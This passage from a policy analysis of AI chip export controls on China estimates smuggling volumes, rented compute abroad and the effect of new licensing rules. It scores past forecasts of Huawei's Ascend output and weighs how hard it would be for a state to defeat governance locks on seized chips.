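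Epoch AI's second method estimates how many chips vendors sell. Reporters found dozens of vendors in China openly offering export-banned chips, which are legal to sell there. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors were operating in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a total of about 700,000 H100e through 2025. Combining the two methods produces the 660,000 estimate mentioned earlier.

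CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS modelled shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that buy large lots and pass some of them on to China. Its researchers also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call that data patchy and probably unreliable. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not fully independent of CNAS's, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure to estimate smuggling in 2025 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model.

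Trade statistics offer a separate check on Epoch AI's total. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The hardware in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e. If the $3.2 billion gap was all spent on AI servers at those prices, it bought about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. That is about a third of Epoch AI's total through one country, which makes the total look plausible.

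SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reaching China in recent years. Tom's Hardware converts this into as many as 1.5 million B200s, a Blackwell model, by counting only the power of the chips. That would be about 3.75 million H100e, well above the official total of 2.6 million for all AI computing in China in September 2026. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes the rest of the servers and the cooling, at 1.2 kilowatts per H100, it comes to 1.25 million H100e, which is within Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis's figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

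### How long smuggling would take to fill a cluster

The table converts the yearly estimates into waiting times, assuming a steady flow that all goes to one cluster.

| Year and source | H100e smuggled (90% range) | Time to 100,000 H100e | Time to 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 12 months | 9.7 years |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 7.5 months | 6.3 years |
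| 2025, ChinaTalk | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) | 2.5 months | 2.1 years |

Across Epoch AI's range for 2025, filling the smaller cluster would take four weeks to six months, and filling the larger one would take nine months to five years. No comparable measurement exists for 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes 276,000 smuggled chips for the year, or 4% of planned American production (Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026)). That is almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

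Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of smuggling works out to 40,000 H100e a month, four times what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The smuggled chips are also easier to use for training than Huawei's. But they went to many buyers, and a government that wanted them in one cluster would have to outbid those buyers or requisition the chips from them.

The waiting times also depend on smuggling networks already existing. Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023, when the US tightened its controls. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. A country with experienced brokers might therefore need only a few months to get started, but one without them could take longer.

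### What limits the flow

Smuggling a cluster of 100,000 H100e would mean moving 12,500 bulky eight-chip H100 servers, or about 5,000 servers with B200s. The Taiwanese group would have had to repeat its deliveries nearly 70 times to supply one. Nvidia's 72-chip units would take fewer shipments, but each weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so they are harder to move and install without being noticed. Without support from Nvidia, the buyer must also find its own spare parts and engineers.

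Money is a weaker limit, at least for 100,000 H100e. Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At the top of that range, 100,000 H100e of mostly Blackwell hardware would cost $3 billion to $3.5 billion, and a million over $30 billion. Such large purchases would probably push prices up further. In July 2026, Expansión cited a Financial Times report that black-market prices had doubled in recent months.

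Large orders also attract inspections. Nvidia insisted on visiting one buyer in person because of the size of its order, 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Allen describes smuggling networks that prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other servers. But every extra broker, driver and technician involved might inform on the smugglers. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, as the US financial regulator does.

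CNAS found in 2025 that the profits from three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement can also be slow, since 26 months passed between the first inspection and the blacklisting. Smuggling at Epoch AI's 2025 rate would have brought in about a million H100e in that time. Governments would probably act faster if they knew that a country was replacing its chips after a dispute over locks, so the 2025 rate should be treated as an optimistic assumption for smuggling after such a dispute. However, the country could also smuggle chips in beforehand and store them.

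### Rented chips abroad

Renting banned chips in other countries has been easier for Chinese companies than smuggling them. In 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say clearly whether the rule covered renting out the chips' computing power (The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). Chinese technology firms now lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main hub, according to The Korea Times. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026)).

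China uses enough rented chips to make smuggling harder to estimate. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. By Zakaria's count, rented chips provided more than twice as much compute as smuggled ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found patterns in the published weights of leading models from Moonshot and DeepSeek that he attributes to training on Blackwells. This does not prove smuggling because, as Fernholz notes, those Blackwells could have been in offshore data centres.

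Rented compute adds nothing to U(t), the unlocked stock, because the operator or the host country can cut it off. It can still help a government that prepares early, because the government can train a model abroad and copy the weights home. After a break, the government would then need only enough domestic chips to run the model.

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has restricted large-scale renting. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.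 To reach 100,000 H100e without a licence, a customer would need more than 130 separate sites and could not link them for one training run.

The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later uses them for a restricted customer (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users, so companies may be able to disguise other work as recommender systems. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-based companies that meet reporting requirements (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

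It is too early to tell how the rule will affect smuggling. The extra licences should make it harder to buy chips through Southeast Asia. But Chinese firms that could rent chips abroad had less reason to smuggle them, and some may now turn to the black market.

### Chips that report their location or carry locks

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House testimony, Nvidia said that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use software that verifies the location and identity of their chips. Huang told senators that the company had developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to detect and prevent smuggling. Checking each chip digitally would be much quicker than sending people to count servers, and would make it harder to fool inspectors with copied labels. Smugglers could disconnect the chips or remove the software, but Nvidia would then know which customer's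 chips had stopped reporting and could ask that customer about them.

Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The Remote Access Security Act would apply export-control law to rented computing, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip sales to China. A fourth bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking tools. On 12 November, three House committee chairs called on Congress to include all four in the annual defence bill (The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026)). Warren told the hearing transcribed by Hendrix that Nvidia's lobbying had kept chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence bill. On 3 December she was still trying to get the bills passed.

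Location reports would mainly reduce M(t) by exposing a supplier after its first missing shipment, before it could send many more. They would not stop a chip from working after it arrived. A working governance lock would make a chip far less useful to smugglers. With Petrie's embedded off-switch, the chip would need new licences to work after shipping, and with a three-month update interval, it might run for a few weeks. Either way, it would add to the rebuild only if engineers could break the lock.

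Once new chips had locks, smugglers would look for older chips without them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips to China through 2025. If locks started in 2027, 43 million H100e would still be unlocked, and 3% of that would be 1.3 million H100e, or 13 times the amount in the Grok 4 example.

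## How forecasts about export controls on China have turned out

Any estimate of rebuild time depends on forecasts of what a country can make, hoard or smuggle after a cut-off. Officials and analysts have made many such forecasts about China, and enough of the forecast dates have now passed to check how reliable the forecasts are.

Huawei does not publish production figures, so the best available check on forecasts of chip volumes is Epoch AI's estimates of 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. These draw partly on SemiAnalysis's data, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than if their estimates were independent. Comparisons also depend on whether a forecast counts dies, finished chips or H100e, because the 910C and the 950 each have two dies but provide about 0.8 and 0.5 H100e respectively.

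### Chip volumes

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He warned Congress not to take comfort in the low number. Epoch AI's later estimate is four times as high. Kessler's figure is easier to defend as an estimate of what Huawei could have made without foreign parts, because much of Huawei's 2025 output used TSMC dies and Korean memory.

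Six months later, American officials erred in the opposite direction. They concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to an insider in a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's estimate is 430,000. The officials may have considered only logic dies, since Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for them. According to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*, the officials' forecast was part of the assessment that led President Trump in December 2025 to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

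Mistaking dies for chips can easily make a forecast look right. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*). The 1.6 million is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, but Epoch AI's figure is for chips, which together contain three million dies. The table assumes that all the dies not meant for 910Cs were meant for 950s.

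| Unit | Reported plan for 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 910Cs | 600,000 | 430,000 |
| Finished chips of all types | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Dies in those chips | 1.6 million | 3 million |
| H100e | 580,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei therefore made fewer 910Cs than it had planned, but its total output was almost twice as many chips as planned, with about 50% more computing power.

Some analysts who doubted that the controls would hold China back also overestimated Huawei. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Patel and colleagues' figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's for 2025 add up to 1.3 million.

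*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) defended the controls with two scenarios for Huawei's chip production. The median scenario was 400,000 chips in 2025 and one million in 2026, and the aggressive scenario was twice as many in both years. Epoch AI's estimates match the aggressive scenario for 2025 and fall halfway between the two for 2026. McGuire's main conclusion still held, because even in his aggressive scenario Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

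Nvidia's output is so much larger than Huawei's that doubling the estimate for Huawei barely changes how the two compare. The time a country needs to replace locked chips is much more sensitive to errors in production forecasts, because a country that makes half as many chips as expected needs twice as long to fill a cluster.

McGuire also seems to have confused SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2025 and 2026. He cites the firm as expecting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 for that year. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 910Cs made with Chinese memory in 2026.

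### Memory, process nodes and lithography

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that memory would replace logic as the main limit on Ascend production by the end of the year. The shortages and high prices of 2026 suggest they were right, although some analysts still consider SMIC's capacity the more immediate limit.

Forecasters were less accurate about how the memory shortage would affect output. They expected China to make fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 if smuggling stopped, but production nearly doubled, mostly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Without the 950PR, output would have fallen from 800,000 chips to 750,000, or from about 580,000 H100-equivalents to 504,000, so the forecast was right about chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

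In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman made the more cautious forecast that Chinese hardware would stay at least one generation behind, and so far it has. They also suggested that if past trends continued, Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation, though they warned that the HBM controls might prevent this. Instead, the gap widened. Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C, and its new Rubin chip has 5.5 times that of the 950DT.

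Forecasts about process nodes have been wrong when they assumed that chipmakers needed the best tool. SMIC began making 7 nm chips in 2022, which CSIS says was well beyond what experts had thought possible with its older machines. But *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) points out that TSMC and Samsung had already made 7 nm chips in volume using multipatterning.

In late 2024, Bloomberg's sources correctly predicted that Huawei's Ascend chips would be stuck at 7 nm until at least 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*). Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the same SMIC process for the Ascend 960 in 2027. But the 2024 forecast was a poor guide to how many chips Huawei would make, because the company roughly tripled its yearly output between 2024 and 2026 without moving to a much better process.

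Predictions of Chinese EUV machines have been too optimistic. CSIS reported that Huawei had a prototype in testing and aimed to make 5 nm chips by 2026, with volume production in 2027. As of December 2026, no Chinese EUV machine is known to be in production.

Huawei's own launch dates have been more reliable. In September 2025, it scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth (TrendForce, 2025). It launched the 950PR on time and the 950DT early. Huawei has since announced an earlier date for the 960DT too, but at the same event it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026).

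### Chinese models and Nvidia's market share

American policymakers long assumed that nobody could compete at the frontier of AI without huge numbers of the newest chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out only four months earlier. Goujon and colleagues argue that R1 did not remove the need for large amounts of compute, because richer developers could adopt DeepSeek's methods and build even bigger models. R1 also provides little evidence about Huawei's chips, since DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia hardware.

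By December 2025, some White House officials believed that the controls had more or less failed, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. Capable Chinese models are weak evidence for that view, because Chinese laboratories can train them on imported, smuggled or rented Nvidia chips even if the controls on chipmaking are working.

Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90% before the controls, and Jensen Huang put it at 50% in May 2025. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia and AMD to face almost no competition in China once Huawei had used up its foreign memory. That memory lasted longer than they expected, and about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 chips probably don't need it. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* gives a rough projection for the end of 2026.

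The Trump administration hoped that selling the H200 to China would make Huawei compete with American chips there again. Within a week, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). In August 2026, Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

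McGuire thought China had almost certainly refused the weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips. This now looks doubtful, because Beijing kept restricting purchases after Washington offered better ones, although it did let DeepSeek buy H200s.

### Scores and recurring errors

| Date | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | SMIC can't make 7 nm chips with its older machines | It began in 2022 | Too low for China |
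| Late 2024 | Ascends stay at 7 nm until at least 2026 | They did | Right |
| Around early 2025 | 1.9 million Ascends in 2024–25 (CSIS) | About 1.3 million | Too high |
| Around early 2025 | Huawei makes 5 nm chips with its own EUV machines by 2026 | None in production | Too high |
| January 2025 | Competing at the frontier takes huge numbers of the newest chips | R1 came close to o1 within four months | Too low, at least in the short run |
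| June 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 (Kessler) | About 800,000 | Too low |
| September 2025 | Memory becomes the main limit by the end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | It probably did | Probably right |
| September 2025 | Fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 without smuggling (Patel and colleagues) | Output nearly doubled | Too low |
| September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 (Huawei's reported plan) | About 3 million | Too low |
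| December 2025 | A few million 910Cs in 2026 (US officials) | About 430,000 | Too high |
| December 2025 | Huawei makes at most about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 (McGuire) | Just under 4% | Right |
| December 2025 | H200 sales bring American competition back to China | Beijing restricted purchases | Wrong so far |

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what China could do with machines and parts it already had. Kessler's figure allowed too little for stockpiled and illegally acquired parts. The sceptics about SMIC, and later Patel and colleagues, underestimated how far Chinese firms could get with inferior substitutes. Anyone estimating rebuild time should therefore start with an inventory of a country's chips, parts and machines, then consider whether a worse part could replace each missing one. For example, a chip with slow memory may be good enough for a government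 in an emergency, even if it would be a poor choice for a company.

Forecasts that overestimated China's progress often treated a prototype as if it were a production line. SMIC took two to three years to go from making its first new phone processors for Huawei to making AI dies in large numbers. Even after the first large deployments of the 950DT, some buyers faced a wait of about a year. If a country has only a working sample of something it needs, a new estimate should add one to three years before volume production, and more for a machine as difficult to make as an EUV scanner.

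Forecasters also err when they count only one input. The scarcest input limits how many chips a country can finish, so forecasters need to estimate logic dies, memory and packaging separately, and convert to H100 equivalents (H100e) only at the end.

Even careful forecasts have been off by a factor of two or more within about a year, and Kessler's was off by a factor of four. Suppose an estimate says that a country will make 10,000 H100e a month and so need ten months to make 100,000. If the true rate is four times higher, the country will need two and a half months. If it is four times lower, the country will need 40 months. For a country like China, with working factories and large stocks, the record suggests that shorter times are more likely than forecasters tend to assume. The record doesn't suggest this for a country that still has to develop the technology.

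### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang argues that keeping American chips out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve its products, set its own standards and then expand abroad. In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, he wrote, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" (IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*). Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang values the Chinese market at $50 billion, but the argument could still be right.

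The controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy Huawei's weaker Ascend chips and rewrite their software to use them. Few would do either if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. ByteDance committed more than $5.6 billion to Ascends in 2026, up from almost nothing, and that money helps pay for Huawei's expansion (The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*). Larger production runs help manufacturers find and fix defects. Epoch AI says that Chinese laboratories short of compute have a strong incentive to help Huawei improve its software, and that their feedback could shape its next chips, but it thinks this process has only just begun.

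If Huang is right, a country under controls would have more factories, better software and more experienced engineers by the time it lost access to locked chips, and could replace them faster. Locks could have a similar effect to a ban on sales, because a company that fears foreign keyholders will switch off its chips may prefer worse ones that it controls.

Japanese and Dutch toolmakers similarly argue that if they stopped servicing their machines in China, Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and learn to do without them. In October 2022, Washington made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese chip lines. Goujon and colleagues write that, as of February 2025, Japan and the Netherlands had refused to impose the same rule for machines already installed. Meanwhile, SMIC reportedly raised its yield on Ascend dies from 20% to 40% in a year. The MATCH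 Act, which is still before Congress, would press allied governments to stop their toolmakers from servicing machines in China (The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

Defenders of the controls reply that China would have built this industry anyway. In a 2017 national plan, its government named AI hardware as a weakness, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, before it lost access to TSMC. Beijing has also restricted the H200, which suggests that it would protect Huawei even if Washington allowed every sale. But Chinese efforts have grown a great deal since the controls began. Huawei became a major buyer of chipmaking equipment within two years, and by late 2025 Beijing was backing domestic chipmakers with up to $70 billion in incentives (Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*). The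 controls probably caused some of this growth, though nobody can say how much.

The defenders' better argument is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. More demand can't increase output much until factories get more memory and chipmaking machines, which other controls restrict. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the controls on chipmaking tools are the United States' most decisive advantage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also defended those controls in June 2026, even though his administration had approved the H200 sales.

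With enough HBM, the five million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues forecast would have provided about four million H100e in 2026, more than four times Huawei's estimated output. Given the record of such forecasts, this one could easily be double the true figure, but even then the memory controls would have cut output by more than half.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. For a government that has to replace its chips within a year or two, memory and chipmaking machines matter far more than a protected market. Over ten years, the revenue and experience Huawei gains from that market could help China make its own memory and machines, which would strengthen Huang's argument. It is too soon to test this, because China's first immersion scanners and HBM3E only reached early production in 2026.

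Selling unlocked chips would also shorten a rebuild immediately. In one scenario McGuire considers, Nvidia sells China three million H200s in a year. That is about three million H100e, more than three times Huawei's 2026 output, and China could keep using them after a break. Sales on that scale would lengthen a rebuild only if they held Huawei back enough to outweigh the extra chips. H200s with working locks would compete with Huawei without adding to China's unlocked stock, but Beijing would have even more reason to refuse them.

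## Putting seized chips back to use

If the locks on chips sold to China stopped working, those chips would join its unlocked stock. A government that seized locked chips could study them in its own laboratories for as long as it liked. R(t), the number of locked chips that engineers have put back to use, depends on how quickly they could open the locks and how many chips still worked afterwards. No such locks are in large-scale use, so the evidence comes from design proposals, security reviews and experience with other hardware.

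Some locks would leave a seized chip partly usable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, under which a chip would run at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would do the work of 1,000, and the Grok 4 run would take 40 years.

### One-off costs and costs per chip

Engineers would first have to find a method that worked on a given chip design, and then apply it to every chip. Let T₀ be the time they need to find the method, h the number of chips they can handle per day, and s the share of chips that still work afterwards. Until they run out of chips, the number recovered by day t is

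R(t) = s × h × (t − T₀)

If the government finds a weakness in software that every chip runs, it may be able to apply the same workaround to all of them within days, so T₀ would account for nearly all the delay. If each chip needs physical work, h and s matter much more. Petrie and colleagues would ideally like to make circumvention impossible, but their easier goal is to make it too expensive per device to be worthwhile.

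The table shows what would happen to 100,000 seized H100s at different rates. All the rates are assumptions, and the times exclude T₀.

| Type of work | Chips handled per day | Share that survive | Time to handle all 100,000 | Working chips | Grok 4 run on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software copied to every chip | 10,000 | 100% | 10 days | 100,000 | 146 days |
| Fast physical production line | 1,000 | 80% | 100 days | 80,000 | 183 days |
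| Slower production line | 200 | 50% | 16 months | 50,000 | 293 days |
| Laboratory work | 20 | 10% | 14 years | 10,000 | 4 years |

The slower production line would recover about 3,000 chips a month, less than a third of what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. The faster line would recover about 24,000 a month. Seized chips would therefore help a rebuild much only if engineers could make recovering them close to ordinary manufacturing.

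The cost per working chip also depends on whether the government can copy the solution to each chip at little cost and without losses. Suppose it spends $1 billion finding a method and $5,000 applying it to each of 100,000 chips, and half of them survive. It pays $1.5 billion for 50,000 working chips, or $30,000 each, which is about the top of Epoch AI's price range for smuggled chips. If it could copy the solution at almost no cost and without losses, it would pay about $10,000 per chip for 100,000 chips and $1,000 per chip for a million.

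No one appears to have published an estimate of T₀ for a state. A government that already owned locked chips could start looking for a method years before it broke with the keyholders, so T₀ might be over by the day of the seizure. O'Gara and colleagues note that the longer a chip stays in service, the more time attackers have to find weaknesses. They suggest using a variety of chip designs and fixing known flaws in each new generation. Engineers with a mix of chips might then have to find a new method for each design.

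### Thousands of locks on each chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch uses thousands of separately licensed security blocks to make each chip as hard as possible to unlock. He estimates that each block needs under 40,000 transistors, because checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, the 0.5% of an H100 given earlier. That would be about 0.2% of the 208 billion transistors on Nvidia's newer B200.

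Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for circuits that protect each block against interference and against measurements that reveal secret keys. Petrie's main design needs less of this protection because it checks signatures with a public key and stores no secret on the chip. Even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. The design work may be a bigger problem, since chipmakers would have to fit thousands of blocks into an already crowded layout without slowing the chip down.

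In computer security, an attacker usually needs to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attack. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because unlocking one block would leave thousands of others on the same chip locked.

When a chip has many blocks, even a small risk of damaging it at each one can leave few usable chips. Suppose engineers have a 99.9% chance of getting past each block without damaging the chip, and that success at one block has no effect on the next. Their chance of getting past all 10,000 is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so they would save four or five of 100,000 seized chips. If they had to defeat only half the blocks, they would save about 670. To save half the chips while defeating every block, they would need a success rate of 99.993% per block.

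This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, which is the most important untested part of the claim. Thousands of copies of one circuit would all share any mistake in it, so someone who found one mistake might be able to open every block on every chip. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography or none at all. He also suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only part of the stock.

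Nobody has built an AI chip with these blocks, so it is unknown whether designers could make all useful work on the chip depend on them, how often faulty blocks would stop legitimate users, or how many chips would survive an attempt to remove the lock. Petrie's arguments suggest that a physical method that unlocks one chip would be hard to repeat on others, but they include no measured value for h or s.

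The design is also meant only to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, which Petrie takes to mean 10,000 or more. A government that wanted to run a few copies of a model would need far fewer. One copy of a trillion-weight model fits on 16 H100s, so even laboratory work at the lowest rates in the table would recover enough chips for one copy in about eight days.

### Locks in firmware or in a single module

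A lock in firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip's own processors, is much quicker to introduce. CNAS suggested in 2024 that firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. But such a lock depends on security features the chip already has, and those may be weak. If a government found a flaw it could exploit through software, it could probably use the same exploit on every chip of that design. The manufacturer could fix the flaw in an update, but a government that had seized the chips would have no reason to install it.

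FlexHEG puts the main controls in a second processor inside a protective enclosure. Ansari considers one enclosure easier to strengthen than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but this design creates a single point of failure, because a software flaw in the second processor might unlock every chip. Without such a flaw, engineers would have to get into each enclosure separately.

With one chip in each enclosure, 100,000 chips would mean 100,000 separate jobs, but with 72 in each there would be only about 1,400. Petrie and colleagues warn that larger enclosures give an attacker more chips for each success. However, they are quicker to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip.

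An enclosure can also reduce the survival rate if it disables the chip when somebody tampers with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* makes that response optional. If designers choose it, every failed attempt leaves the government with fewer chips. But a false alarm could destroy an ordinary owner's working chip, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare false alarms would cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips.

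Which of these locks a seized chip has will depend partly on when it is seized. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in protection to leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Chips without built-in protection would therefore remain useful there until 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work begins. Many chips seized before then would probably have firmware locks, locks added after manufacture, or no locks.

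### Resistance to a state

O'Gara and colleagues call a lock "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat it. A "tamper-resistant" lock is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not for all. A "tamper-evident" lock only shows an inspector that somebody has interfered with it. No existing AI chip has a lock known to be tamper-proof against a state.

RAND's 2024 study, which Ansari quotes, found that the existing security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia built those features to keep cloud customers' data private. RAND called for more research into whether hardware controls could stay secure when an adversary has the chips.

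In August 2024, flexHEG researchers Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best secure enclosures. By April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* judged that states probably could, though it found the cost per device hard to estimate. Both judgments are based on published work, and states may have better secret methods or defences.

The best commercial enclosures protect small processors that handle encryption keys. In April 2025, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and need very fast connections to other chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved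 problem.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the current version of the FIPS standard was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. It describes protection against them as an active area of research and gives the same estimate that CNAS gave in January 2024, 18 months to four years, so the expected completion date is now more than two years later.

Reviewers disagree most about whether a state that can physically defeat the protection on one chip could do the same to thousands. Ansari accepts that a state with specialised laboratories could defeat it on individual chips, but considers doing so on thousands economically implausible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* takes the possibility more seriously, since a government that openly broke an agreement could assign thousands of experts to the problem and set up a systematic process for disabling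 the locks. Neither source gives a cost or a rate at which chips could be processed.

Ansari's argument is convincing for a chip with thousands of independent blocks, each of which might need delicate work. It is weaker for a lock in a single module, especially if one enclosure holds many chips. Economic plausibility also depends on the buyer, since a government that cannot get chips elsewhere might pay far more than the $30,000 in the earlier example.

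Ansari sees a greater danger in sabotage before the chips are finished. A state that secretly weakened the lock during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run, and would then need to do almost no work on each chip. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for changes. These checks would be especially important if a country that might later seize the chips had also helped to make them.

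For international agreements, Ansari recommends tamper-evident hardware combined with inspections, similar to the safeguards on nuclear material. This would help against a government that was cheating in secret, but it would do little after an open seizure, when the government had already expelled the inspectors and no longer cared whether its tampering could be detected.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

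Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is a public example of a manufacturer restricting how buyers could use its chips. Nvidia launched it on a consumer graphics card in February 2021. By May 2022, a little over 14 months later, miners could restore full mining speed on most of the affected cards.

This is a poor guide to how long a governance lock would last. The limiter slowed one kind of calculation on a consumer product and did not require licence renewals. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers and did not need to protect them against a government laboratory. The miners also had far fewer resources than a state. Once they had a software solution, they could copy it to other cards with almost no extra work, so the case provides no evidence about h or s for locks that require physical work on each chip.

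### Repair and refitting in China

Chinese firms already have experience taking Nvidia hardware apart and reassembling it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Independent workshops in China also repair Nvidia's data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues do not say how many cards were converted, and there appears to be no reliable national count of conversions or repairs.

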